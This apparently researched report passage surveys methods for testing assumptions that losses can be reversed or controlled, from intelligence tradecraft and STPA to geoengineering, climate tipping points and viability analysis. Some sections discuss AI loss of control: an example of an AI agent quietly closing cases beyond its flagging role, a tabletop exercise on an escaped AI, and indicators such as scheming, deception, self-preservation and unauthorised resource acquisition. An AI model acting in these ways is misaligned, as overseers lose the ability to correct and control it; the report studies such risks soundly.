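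If officials are overconfident in a safety plan they selected, the cause may be beliefs they held before selecting it. In that case, asking them to rate every plan before they choose would reveal more than asking them afterward to defend their choice.

A control can also reassure people without doing anything. Clark and Wohl describe a study in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on anxiety. Patients who had a dial that supposedly reduced the gas had fewer symptoms, even though the dial was not connected to the supply. An emergency shutdown that nobody has tested could reassure a risk committee in the same way.

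### Planning less when moves can be undone

People also plan differently when they think they can reverse their decisions. In *Decision reversals in sequential decision-making*, participants connected cities on a map with a limited budget for roads, with or without the option to undo their moves. Those who could undo moves planned less thoroughly at the start, but they improved their routes by reversing moves, mostly to correct errors, and got better results. Kim, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Undoing in human planning*, found a similar benefit in almost the same task.

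Planning less was sensible in the experiments because people could undo a road on the map completely and without penalty. The same habit would be dangerous when building a real road through a forest. The experiments did not test whether people carry the habit over to such cases, so they only suggest how a false belief in reversibility could lead to careless planning.

An undo option can also make people feel more successful than they are. In the virtual-reality tasks of *Just Undo It* (2024), participants used undo whenever it was available and thought they had done better with it, but their performance did not consistently improve.

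People also don't always reverse course when they can. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Common Cognitive Bias Gets a Name, Definition* describes an experiment in which 75% of participants wanted to switch to an easier task. When the researchers framed the same switch as doubling back, only 25% wanted to. An analyst who shows that a government could reverse a policy therefore still has to ask whether it would.

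In software, it is easy to see that an undo command may not fully reverse an action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) examines AI agents that operate other programs and lists five conditions for a claim of restoration: a record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a verified recovery path, protection for work done since, and no irreversible effects outside the system. An agent may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup, but it cannot make a customer forget an email it has sent. The same conditions can help check a government's claim that it can reverse a policy.

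### The Key Assumptions Check

Intelligence agencies adopted more formal ways of questioning their own reasoning after wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. One of the simplest is the Key Assumptions Check, which CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* sets out in four steps:

1. Write down the current conclusion.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that has to be true for the conclusion to hold.
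3. Ask of each premise why it must be true, and whether it would hold under all conditions.
4. Keep the premises that the conclusion cannot do without, and note what information would undermine them.

The primer's example is the search for the Washington-area sniper in 2002. Many people assumed that the killer was a white man acting alone in a white van. Checking these assumptions would have shown that each was only likely or possible. The killers were two black men in a blue car.

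*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce) describes a CIA assessment built around a check of assumptions. Its writers identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each, they set out the evidence on both sides, the gaps in that evidence, and what would follow if the assumption was wrong. They also asked whether the assumption had once been true but no longer was. An appendix recorded how confident they were in each assumption, including dissenting views, and how much the conclusion depended on it.

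That last question is especially useful over long horizons, because a premise about control can become false without anyone noticing. A ministry that could trace an outbreak ten years ago may have since lost its laboratories. Putting such a premise in writing helps because critics can then dispute it, as they can with the 100-year limit on relying on guards at American nuclear waste sites.

The check requires people to list what they take for granted, which they find difficult. A group whose members share a background may produce a long list and still miss a premise that an outsider would notice at once.

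### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND, an American research institute, developed a more elaborate method for the US Army. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) start from an existing plan and look for the assertions about the future that it relies on. They count an assumption as important only if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing" in a later book of the same name.

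One Army concept in the study assumed that the Army would fight alongside allies and that its long-range weapons would be effective. The first assumption was unimportant in this technical sense, even though the Army valued its allies, because the Army could operate in much the same way without them. The second was important because the whole concept would be at risk if the weapons were ineffective.

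The researchers found 23 assumptions behind the concept, 15 explicit and eight implicit. They considered the implicit ones the hardest to identify but probably the most fruitful. To find them, they looked at the choices in a plan and asked what would have to be true for those choices to be right. They also looked for what the plan left out. For example, a concept that relies heavily on long-range weapons but never discusses what to do if they fail assumes that they will work.

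Planners next ask which important assumptions are *vulnerable*, meaning that some plausible event could make them fail within the planning horizon. For each of these they define three things:

- A **signpost** is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in the assumption's vulnerability.
- A **shaping action** tries to protect the assumption, or to bring about its failure if that would be welcome.
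- A **hedging action** prepares the organisation for the assumption to fail anyway.

For example, a national food reserve meant to help people recover from a catastrophe may depend on trucks having fuel. A signpost could be fuel stocks falling below 30 days' supply, a shaping action could be protecting the depots, and a hedging action could be keeping part of the food in every town.

The method works less well over long horizons for two reasons. Dewar and colleagues note that without a planning horizon every assumption is vulnerable, and over a thousand years nearly all of them are, so identifying the vulnerable ones no longer narrows the list. Signposts also help only if they appear while people can still act. For example, the death of the last breeding pair is of little use as a signpost for the loss of a species, because it comes too late to prevent that loss.

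The Army study also concentrated on assumptions about things the Army had little or no control over. This made sense for planning doctrine, but an analyst looking for hidden assumptions about control also has to examine what the organisation believes about itself, for example that its orders will arrive and its staff will obey them.

### Opposing groups and imagined failures

The management researchers Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff thought a single group would struggle to see its own assumptions. Their method in *Challenging Strategic Planning Assumptions* (1981), Strategic Assumption Surfacing and Testing, uses disagreement between groups to expose them. An organiser divides people into groups that favour different strategies. Each group lists everyone who could affect its strategy or be affected by it, and writes down what it assumes about each of them. It then rates each assumption by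 how important it is to the strategy and how certain the group is of it.

The groups present their most important assumptions to one another and debate them. They then try to agree on a revised set and build a strategy on it. If they can't agree, they work out what evidence would settle the remaining disputes.

In one of Mason and Mitroff's cases, groups of managers at a drug company disagreed about whether to raise, lower or keep the price of a product that competed with cheaper generics. Much depended on whether doctors cared about price, and the groups had made different assumptions about this. Listing the people involved is also a good way to find a controller the analysis has left out. A group that writes "future governments will maintain the dam" has at least named somebody whose behaviour it can question.

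Groups tend to concentrate on assumptions they rate as important and uncertain, so they may not debate one that everybody wrongly considers certain. The method therefore needs groups that differ in what they take for granted as well as in what they recommend.

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised a quicker method, the *premortem*, in a 2007 article. Before a project begins, its leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed completely. Each member spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. The team members then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have shared them all, and use the list to improve the plan.

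The exercise makes it easier to voice doubts because everyone has to find a reason for failure, so nobody looks disloyal. The leader usually asks why a plan failed, but to expose an assumption of reversibility, the leader could ask why an attempt to undo the plan failed: "It is 2070. The government ordered the programme to stop 20 years ago, and it is still running. What happened?"

### Drawing the control structure

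STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method from safety engineering that deals directly with control. Older methods mostly trace accidents to broken parts. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. The analyst works through four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system, called hazards, could lead to them.
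2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each instruction, what it acts on, and what information comes back.
3. For each instruction, ask how it could be unsafe. The controller might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or carry on too long.
4. Work out what could cause each of these errors.

The drawing can expose a hidden assumption before detailed analysis begins. If an analyst has written "the regulator will intervene" but can't draw an arrow showing how information reaches the regulator, the analyst has assumed a sensor that may not exist.

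*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to AI. It provides prompts about ways AI could cause control to fail in each part of a control loop, covering the controller's decision rules, its model of the process it controls, the process itself, and the sensors, actuators and delays. The paper demonstrates this on a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

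The prompts about the controller's understanding of the system are useful because a control can work while the person using it is mistaken about what the system is doing. Supervisors at such an agency might believe that an AI agent only flags suspicious messages, even though it has also started closing cases, and so see no reason to press the stop button.

Barrett and colleagues apply their framework only to a simple control loop during operation. It does not yet fully cover multiple AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or cases with no single controller. The last gap is serious for long-horizon analysis because humanity has no single controller. Barrett and colleagues also do not address whether people should build more capable systems, and they consider it an open question whether the framework could apply to AI far more capable than today's.

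### "It can be stopped at any time"

People sometimes defend solar geoengineering by claiming that it would be easy to reverse. In the most studied proposal, aircraft would spray sulphur compounds into the stratosphere to form tiny particles that reflect sunlight. The programme looks reversible because these particles fall out within a year or two. An analyst using a Key Assumptions Check would list the premises behind the claim.

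| Premise | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| People would notice harm and trace it to the particles | Droughts also happen naturally, so it may take decades to identify the cause |
| Those in charge would agree to stop | A country whose harvests had improved might refuse |
| Everyone spraying would obey | Another country could carry on with its own aircraft |
| The particles would soon disappear | This is well supported: the cooling after the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 faded within a few years |
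| The harm would end with the spraying | A farm family that had lost its land would not get it back |
| Stopping would itself be harmless | The warming that the particles had masked would return quickly |

The last premise is the most disputed. Spraying does not remove carbon dioxide, which may keep building up while the particles cool the planet. Suppose the particles mask 1°C of warming, and two-thirds of it returns within ten years of a sudden stop. The world would warm by about 0.7°C in a decade, compared with roughly a quarter of a degree per decade now. Researchers call this rapid warming *termination shock*.

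Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira estimated in 2007 that abruptly ending a large solar geoengineering programme could cause warming up to 20 times as fast as the rate at that time. In 2018 Christopher Trisos and colleagues calculated how fast species would have to move to stay at the same temperature. After a sudden stop, the global median speed would exceed 10 kilometres a year, which is faster than many plants and animals could move.

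Andy Parker and Pete Irvine replied in the same year that these studies show how bad termination shock would be but not how likely it is. Stopping a small programme would not cause a severe shock, because it would have masked too little warming. If a large one broke down, operators would have some months to restart it before temperatures rose much, because the particles take time to fall out of the air. Countries could keep spare aircraft, and if one country stopped, others would have a strong reason to take over. A government that wanted to end the programme could phase it out gradually. Parker and Irvine concluded that with backup equipment, and agreement among a few powerful countries, the system should withstand all but the most extreme catastrophes.

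The exception is important for a long-horizon analyst. In 2013, Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described a "double catastrophe", in which a war or pandemic stops the spraying and the survivors then face rapid warming as well. Spare aircraft in three countries protect well against a fire at one base, but much less well against a war that involves all three. If such a war had a 0.2% chance of starting each year, a century-long programme would have an 18% chance of being hit by one.

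The two sides disagree less about physics than about how much warming people would let the particles mask and how long institutions would keep the programme running. Their arguments also show that the original claim combines two claims, that operators could stop the spraying at once and that they could stop it with little harm. After a large programme they could not do both, because limiting the harm would mean winding the spraying down over decades. With 1°C masked, a wind-down over 50 years would add about 0.2°C of warming per decade.

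STPA helps to test the gradual version, by treating "wind down the spraying" as an instruction that can go wrong.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the instruction | Countries can't agree that the particles caused a famine |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | A new government grounds all the aircraft overnight |
| It comes at the wrong time | Operators begin before people have cut emissions, so the two kinds of warming add up |
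| It ends too soon | Halfway through, a hot summer leads one country to start spraying again |

Planners could use Assumption-Based Planning to choose precautions against these errors. They could track the amount of warming masked as a signpost, because it determines how dangerous a sudden stop would be. Capping that amount by treaty would be a shaping action, and building up carbon removal to replace the particles during a wind-down would be a hedging action.

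A more honest version of the claim would be: "While the particles mask less than 0.2°C of warming, operators could stop within weeks and cause little harm. Once they mask 1°C, stopping safely would take about 50 years and require a working agreement among the countries involved." These figures are illustrative, but critics could challenge each one.

### Do the techniques work?

The best experiments concern organised disagreement. A devil's advocate attacks a plan without proposing another. In *dialectical inquiry*, which is central to Mason and Mitroff's method, one side presents a plan and the other presents a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared both techniques with ordinary consensus in groups working on a business problem. Judges rated the consensus groups' recommendations and assumptions lowest. Dialectical inquiry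 produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy, which supports using it to bring out hidden assumptions.

But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the decision and keep working together. A method that exposes assumptions may therefore make a plan harder to carry out. In a 1990 review of such experiments, Charles Schwenk favoured devil's advocacy over unchallenged expert advice and found less consistent results for dialectical inquiry.

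Role-played criticism can also backfire. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for their initial position, whereas sincere disagreement prompted more original thinking. Artner and colleagues report that devil's advocacy does not necessarily lead people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes makes them more confident. An organisation that wants its assumptions challenged should probably look for people who really doubt them.

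Evidence from intelligence work is more limited. Artner and colleagues reviewed 63 American intelligence products and found signs of structured techniques in 18, only one of which was built around an assumptions check. Analysts who used the techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others mostly expected current trends to continue. This is encouraging, but analysts may have chosen the techniques for questions that already had several plausible answers. The reviewers also did not test whether the judgements proved correct.

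Their review suggests that writing assumptions down is not enough. Many products from the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, listed key assumptions at the start but offered no alternatives to them. One memo depended on an assumption that the reviewers thought was open to challenge, and they recommended examining what would follow if it was wrong.

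The few controlled tests that Artner and colleagues found had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing clearly improved accuracy in one of two experiments with military analysts and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment, a technique for comparing rival hypotheses reduced the tendency to favour evidence for one's existing view, but only among people without a professional intelligence background. Philip Tetlock found that developing scenarios made forecasts less accurate. Defenders fairly reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare for several futures, not to predict one. An analyst who also needs a probability should estimate it separately.

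David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami later tested the same technique for comparing hypotheses with professional analysts, in an experiment published in 2018. Analysts trained in the technique were slightly less accurate than colleagues who were not. None of these tests measured the Key Assumptions Check, so they provide little evidence about whether it finds hidden premises, but they are a good reason not to assume that a technique works because it is systematic.

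In 2010, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem by asking 178 people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons or simply criticising it did. This is useful if people are overconfident, but a mistake if the plan is sound. Klein also cited a 1989 experiment as evidence that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying its causes. But that experiment mainly counted and classified the reasons people gave, and could not establish that those reasons were right.

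STPA has some evidence from engineering. Nancy Leveson, who developed it, describes a comparison in which teams applied different methods to a real nuclear plant design. The teams did not know that an accident had already happened there, and only the STPA team found the scenario behind it. This is a stronger test than asking people whether they liked a method, because the results could be checked against a real accident. But it is one case, reported by the method's developer, and the plant had known operators and controls.

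The case for Assumption-Based Planning rests mostly on its users' judgment that it is useful. Dewar and colleagues argue that no short-term result can prove a planning method, and that even following one plan for years proves little without a rival plan for comparison. They propose judging a method by whether planners find it useful, and they consider theirs a success by that measure. The difficulty they describe is real, but usefulness to planners is a weak standard, because planners could feel a method was thorough even if it missed the assumption that matters most.

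These methods can all show that a conclusion depends on a premise, but only quantitative tests can show how much the result would change if the premise were false.

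## How can an assumption of reversibility or control be tested?

The most common quantitative test is a sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst changes a model's parameters and sees whether the conclusion changes. This works well for an uncertain number, such as the rate of drilling near a waste repository. It cannot expose an assumption built into the model's structure, because changing the parameters leaves the structure the same. For example, if the three-state model has no transition to permanent loss, changing the rates will not add one.

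### Three settings and one built-in answer

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates how institutions might decline once they delegate decisions to advanced AI. The model follows C, people's capacity to contest and change what the AI recommends. Each year it changes according to

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD − αU)

In Sahoo's model, D is the share of decisions that people leave to AI, and δ is how fast this delegation erodes their capacity. U is 1 when people aren't using their capacity and 0 when they are, and α is how fast unused capacity fades. Sahoo tries three pairs of values for δ and α. Capacity falls below an "irreversibility threshold" after 40–50 years with the slowest losses, 15–20 years with the middle values and 8–12 years with the fastest. Sahoo concludes that the threshold is not an artifact of specific parameter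 values.

That is correct, but only because the equation has no term that can raise C. Even if people took back every decision and used all their remaining capacity, both losses would be zero and C would stay where it was. Every loss in the model is therefore permanent from the first year. The threshold appears in neither of the model's equations, so it has no effect, and the three settings change only how fast C declines.

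A structural test would add a way to recover to the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that institutions rebuild 5% of their missing capacity each year and that recovery becomes impractical below 20% of the original level. The table uses Sahoo's loss rates and assumes that people delegate everything and leave their capacity unused.

| Setting | Loss each year | Falls below 20% without rebuilding | Where capacity settles with rebuilding |
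|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5% | Year 32 | 50% |
| Middle | 17% | Year 9 | 23% |
| Fast | 30% | Year 5 | 14% |

When rebuilding is included, only the fast setting crosses the threshold. Nobody knows whether 5% is realistic, but the original simulation could not have shown that this figure mattered.

Sahoo also argues in words that institutions would not pay to rebuild human expertise once AI was cheaper. This may be right, and the paper offers some evidence. US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover after the financial crisis. This kind of evidence is relevant to recovery, but it covers only one country, and the figures look unreliable because Sahoo equates the $92 billion with about 52% of the federal budget, which is actually several trillion dollars. The paper also reports a recovery under a full set of reforms, although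 its printed equation does not allow one.

A quick way to test any model of this type is to start it beyond the supposed threshold, give the people in it the best available policy, and see whether anything improves. If nothing can improve, irreversibility is the modeler's assumption rather than a finding.

### Adding a tipping point to a climate model

Economists have run a more informative structural test on DICE, a model by William Nordhaus that weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Governments and researchers use such models to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from emitting one more tonne, and so to recommend a carbon price. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, gives the formula for the fraction of economic output that survives T degrees of warming:

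Ω(T) = 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

The damage in any year depends only on that year's temperature. If the temperature falls, the damage shrinks, and the only lasting effect is from the investment lost in the meantime. An analyst could try every plausible value of π₁ and π₂ without questioning this assumption.

*Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points calls for strict climate policy* (Lontzek, Cai and colleagues, 2015) changed the form of the model by multiplying Ω by (1 − J), where J is zero until a tipping point is passed, then rises and never falls. Each degree of warming adds 0.25 percentage points to the annual chance of tipping, and tipping eventually reduces world output by 10%, with the loss building up over 50 years. The recommended carbon price for 2005 rose by about half, from $36.70 to $55.60 per tonne of carbon, although the chance of tipping before 2100 was only about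 13.5%. With a fast and severe tipping event, the price more than tripled.

They then checked whether a steeper damage curve would have had the same effect as the tipping point. Doubling or tripling the exponent in the damage formula made the carbon price grow faster. The tipping point made it grow more slowly, because the extra charge it justified grew at only about half the rate of the original price. Cutting emissions early works like insurance against a loss that could come at any time, and neither steeper curve captured this.

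The best-known result comes from a 2016 study by Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*. They added five tipping points that can trigger one another, and the social cost of carbon rose nearly eightfold, from $15 to $116 per tonne of carbon dioxide. But they also changed the model's assumed preferences about risk and about shifting consumption over time. Their sensitivity tests make it possible to separate the effects of the two changes.

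| | No tipping points | Five tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| DICE's original preferences | $15 | $28 |
| Revised preferences | $36 | $116 |

The tipping points multiply the price by 1.9 under the original preferences and by 3.2 under the revised ones. The eightfold increase therefore reflects the change in preferences as well as irreversible tipping. The researchers call the assumed damages, 5–15% of world output for each event, the most debatable part of their inputs.

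In these models the carbon price usually drops as soon as a system tips, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent the event. The exception is when one event makes another more likely, as when the loss of Greenland's ice threatens the Atlantic currents. The drop follows from treating tipping as an absorbing state, which a system can never leave. If cooling the planet could restore an ice sheet, restoring it would still be a reason to cut emissions after it tipped.

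Other teams get smaller effects. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, combined published models of eight tipping points and found that the tipping points together raise the social cost of carbon by 24.5%, from about $52 to $65 per tonne of carbon dioxide. When they varied their other assumptions too, the average increase was 43%, and the cost at least doubled in about a tenth of the runs. They think they have probably underestimated the effect, partly because the literature leaves out so much. For example, the death of the Amazon rainforest adds only 0.1% because the model they copied counts only the harm from the carbon released.

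In the model, the social cost of carbon depends far more on whether the economy recovers from warming than on whether tipping points are included. If warming does its damage entirely by slowing growth, the social cost of carbon rises to thousands of dollars per tonne.

These studies compare a world with tipping points to one without them, so none isolates the effect of irreversibility. A cleaner test would add a third run in which the system tips and later recovers. The result would depend heavily on the discount rate, which is how much less weight analysts give to losses for each year they lie in the future. At 4% a year, a constant annual loss that lasts forever is only 16% worse than one that ends after 50 years. At 1%, it is about two and a half times as bad. A finding that permanence hardly matters may therefore reflect only a high discount rate.

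Choices that look purely technical, such as the length of a model's time step, also need testing. Cai notes that older versions of DICE, with ten-year steps, recommended carbon taxes up to about 50% higher than a version with annual steps. That difference is as large as the effect of Lontzek and colleagues' default tipping point.

### The last state from which control works

Viability analysis starts from the limits people want a system to stay within and works backwards to find the states from which it still can. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management*, explain its two main concepts. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some sequence of available actions keeps the system within its limits forever. The *capture basin* of a target is the set of states from which some sequence of actions reaches that target. Saying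 that somebody can keep a system safe therefore means that its present state lies in the viability kernel, and saying that a loss is recoverable means that the present state lies in the capture basin of the acceptable states. Unlike the algebraic test for controllability, both concepts account for the limits on what a controller can do.

Take a lake in which pollution grows by 10% a year. Operators can remove at most 5 units a year, and the lake becomes unusable above 80 units. If x is the level of pollution and u the amount removed, then

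x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − u, with u between 0 and 5

At 50 units, a year's growth is 5, so maximum removal holds the level steady. Above 50, growth exceeds the most the operators can remove. The viability kernel therefore runs from 0 to 50, not from 0 to 80.

| Level now | Next year, with maximum removal | When it passes 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 44.5 | Never |
| 50 | 50 | Never |
| 52 | 52.2 | Year 29 |
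| 60 | 61 | Year 12 |
| 70 | 72 | Year 5 |

At a level of 60, the operators have already lost control, even though they are 20 units below the limit. Their best efforts only postpone the breach to the twelfth year. A ten-year projection would not show the breach, because it would end at 76, still within the limit. The operators can also lose control from a lower level by delaying. If they start at 40 and remove nothing for three years, the level reaches 53. Nothing has visibly gone wrong and the level is still 27 units below the limit, but they can no longer prevent a breach.

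The boundary is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. If pollution grows by 8% a year, control fails above 62.5 units, and if it grows by 12%, above about 42. The boundary also depends on which actions the analyst counts. Operators at 60 units could hold the level steady if they bought enough equipment to remove 6 units a year, but they would need it at once. If they waited five years, the level would be 66 and they would need to remove 6.6 units a year.

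Mathias, Anderies and Janssen (2017), in *On our rapidly shrinking capacity to comply with the planetary boundaries*, applied the method to DICE. They looked for every state of the world from which policy could keep atmospheric carbon dioxide below 550 parts per million until 2100, assuming that the rate of emissions cuts could at most double every five years. The set of such states shrinks over time. The lowest possible peak is 440 parts per million if effective policy starts in 2010, 495 if it starts in 2025, and 538 if it starts in 2035. If policy starts any later, every path exceeds 550 parts per million.

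They also asked whether atmospheric carbon dioxide could be back at 350 parts per million in 2100. It could not, even when they tripled the speed at which emissions cuts could grow, but it could once they allowed people to remove slightly more carbon dioxide from the air than they emitted. The loss became reversible when more actions were allowed, so an analyst who reports a point of no return should list the actions the analysis included.

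The calculation is also coarse. Mathias and colleagues gave each of the model's six variables only 11 possible values, which makes about 1.8 million states. A model with 12 variables would have about 3 trillion at the same resolution. The method also finds what a perfectly informed controller *could* do. A government at 45 units of pollution is inside the kernel, but that doesn't mean it will stay within the limits if it has no plans to remove any pollution.

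A system with more variables than the lake can also improve for a while after control is lost. *Control Laws in Aging and Longevity* (2026) uses the viability kernel to describe frailty. A patient outside the kernel may improve under treatment, but no safe treatment available can bring them back within functional limits and keep them there. A few years of improvement are therefore weak evidence that a system is under control.

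### Safe without effort, or only with it

Two states inside the kernel can differ greatly in how much they ask of people. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, classify states by picturing humanity in a boat on a river, part of which is sunny (acceptable) and part dark (unacceptable). Left alone, the boat drifts with the current. Rowing represents management, and in some places the current is too strong to row against. Their main regions are:

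| Region | What is possible there |
|---|---|
| Shelter | The system stays acceptable forever with no management |
| Glade | Management can bring it to a shelter without leaving acceptable states |
| Lake | Management can keep it acceptable forever, or bring it to a shelter by way of unacceptable states |
| Backwater | Management can keep it acceptable, but only by never stopping for good |
| Eddy | It can return to acceptable states again and again, but never stay |
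| Abyss | It will end up permanently unacceptable, whatever anyone does |
| Trench | It is unacceptable and can never return |

In the pollution example, management means removing pollution. The lake has no shelter, because any trace of pollution will grow again once people stop removing it, so below 50 units it is in a backwater. From 50 to 80 units it is in an abyss, although the water is still usable, and above 80 it is in a trench.

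The difference between a shelter and a backwater is the most useful part of the scheme for long-horizon analysis. A report might call both "under control", but only the backwater depends on institutions continuing to work for as long as the analysis runs. How long their work can be interrupted depends on the pollution level. At 20 units, operators could stop removing pollution for nine years and still regain control, but at 45 units a two-year interruption would be too long.

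People in the region Heitzig and colleagues call a lake face a dilemma. They can keep managing the system forever and hope they never lose the ability to do so, or they can accept a bad period on the way to lasting safety. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that a rapid move to a carbon-free economy could pose such a choice, if it temporarily made poorer countries worse off. Their classification can identify the dilemma but cannot resolve it, partly because it treats every unacceptable state alike, whether people are slightly poorer or starving. They also chose their examples for simplicity, and current models are far from able to draw these boundaries for the real Earth system.

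### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

When experts disagree about the model, the probabilities or both, analysts can use robust decision making instead of viability analysis, which needs one agreed model. According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, the central question is what distinguishes the futures in which a plan succeeds from those in which it fails. Analysts run the plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, look for conditions that the failures have in common, and try to change the plan so that it succeeds in more futures.

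The US government has used methods like these to plan for the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. The rules for sharing its water expire at the end of 2026. In January, the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft environmental study, reported how several replacement plans could fail. Under the Supply Driven plan, Lake Powell is likely to fall below an elevation of 3,500 feet if the river's flow averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a ten-year drought. The flow averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year during the worst ten years on record, 2012 to 2021.

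The plan would probably fail in conditions that the river has already experienced, which is useful to know even if people disagree about the probability of another such drought. Brad Udall, a researcher quoted in Sentinel Colorado, thinks the plan is weak because its largest cuts, 2.1 million acre-feet, are too small to keep the basin in balance. He thinks cuts of 3 or 4 million would make it perform much like the stronger alternatives. The operators of the polluted lake have the same problem, because their control fails once they need more of it than they have.

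The method finds only failures that its models can produce. A million runs of Sahoo's equation would include no recoveries, and as many runs of DICE without tipping points would include no permanent damage to the climate. To test an assumption of reversibility, analysts have to include some models in which the loss reverses and some in which it does not.

Their choice of ranges matters too. Suppose the lake is at 60 units, and analysts try every growth rate from 5% to 15% with every removal capacity from 3 to 8 units. The pollution eventually passes the limit in 58% of the runs. If they try capacities up to 12 units, the share falls to 33%. In both cases, failure occurs when a year's growth at 60 units exceeds the removal capacity. That condition is the finding, and the percentages mostly reflect the analysts' choices. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness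 be scenario neutral?* raises this concern about studies of the Colorado basin, where assumptions about the range and independence of uncertain factors could change which policy looks most robust.

### Drills and trial retrievals

Models can show what follows if a shutdown or recovery works, but finding out whether it works usually means trying it. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from its main database. On paper, the company had five backup and replication methods, but none was working reliably. It recovered most of the data only because somebody happened to have made a copy six hours earlier for another purpose. A practice restoration could have revealed the problem, which a list of safeguards would have missed.

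People tend to overestimate how much they can learn about rare failures from drills. A shutdown procedure that fails one time in ten would pass 30 drills in a row about 4% of the time. To be similarly confident that it fails less than one time in a hundred, operators would need about 300 successful drills in a row under realistic conditions.

Discussion exercises are a cheaper way to test whether people understand a loss of control and know who would respond. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes two tabletop exercises in which participants talked through an incident involving an AI system that had escaped control. The exercises revealed a gap in people's understanding of the consequences. Such exercises could also reveal that two agencies each expect the other to order a shutdown, but they can't show whether the machines would stop.

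Some drills are dangerous. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 began during a safety test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. Other drills can't be run at full scale. A grid operator can check that one power station can start without outside electricity, but no operator would black out a continent to measure how long it takes to restore power.

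Trial retrievals have similar limits. At an underground laboratory in Sweden, researchers packed clay around a full-size waste canister, with electric heaters inside instead of spent fuel, and freed it about five years later. This is good evidence that engineers can retrieve one canister, but much weaker evidence that they could retrieve thousands of radioactive ones after a century, when the tunnels have been filled in and the people who dug them are dead. At the Asse salt mine in Germany, operators deposited about 126,000 containers of waste between 1967 and 1978, and groundwater later began seeping in. A 2013 law called for the waste to be removed, but more than a decade later removal had not begun. Most of the delay has come from planning, licensing and the state of the mine, none of which the Swedish trial tested.

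### Records of past recoveries

The historical record includes recoveries under real pressure, but it is selective. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be studied. Suppose 100 animal populations crash, 60 die out before any biologist notices, and 30 of the other 40 recover. The published record would show a recovery rate of 75%, when the true rate is 30%.

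Estimates of how long recovery takes have a related bias. If ten of 20 damaged fisheries recovered after an average of 20 years and the other ten are still damaged after 50, averaging only the completed recoveries gives 20 years. But the fisheries spent a total of 700 years damaged and produced ten recoveries, or one per 70 years. If the chance of recovery is constant, 70 years is the better estimate of the average recovery time, and if some fisheries will never recover, even that is too short.

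The best protection against bias in selecting cases is to choose them before looking at the outcomes. A researcher could list every policy that officials described as reversible in, say, 1990, and find out how many someone later tried to reverse, how many of those attempts succeeded, and what the attempts cost. Failures would then count as much as successes. A bias in the opposite direction is also possible, because quick and easy reversals attract little attention and historians may never record them.

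Even a complete record of past recoveries can be a poor guide to recovery from a global catastrophe. After famines, wars and collapses, survivors could usually get seed, animals, money or migrants from unaffected places. A worldwide disaster would remove that help, so recoveries from local disasters probably make global recovery look easier than it would be.

### Watching for warning signs

Warning indicators, like the signposts in Assumption-Based Planning, are meant to show that an assumption is failing while there is still time to act. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes seven indicators for loss of control of AI: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a system's behaviour. It borrows from intelligence work the distinction between indicators,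 the behaviours to look for, and indications, the documented cases of them.

The scheme sorts the evidence into levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research. At level 2, isolated incidents occur in deployed systems, and at level 3 they form a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The institute finds that all seven behaviours have already appeared in experiments and in deployed systems, so the evidence is at level 2 or higher.

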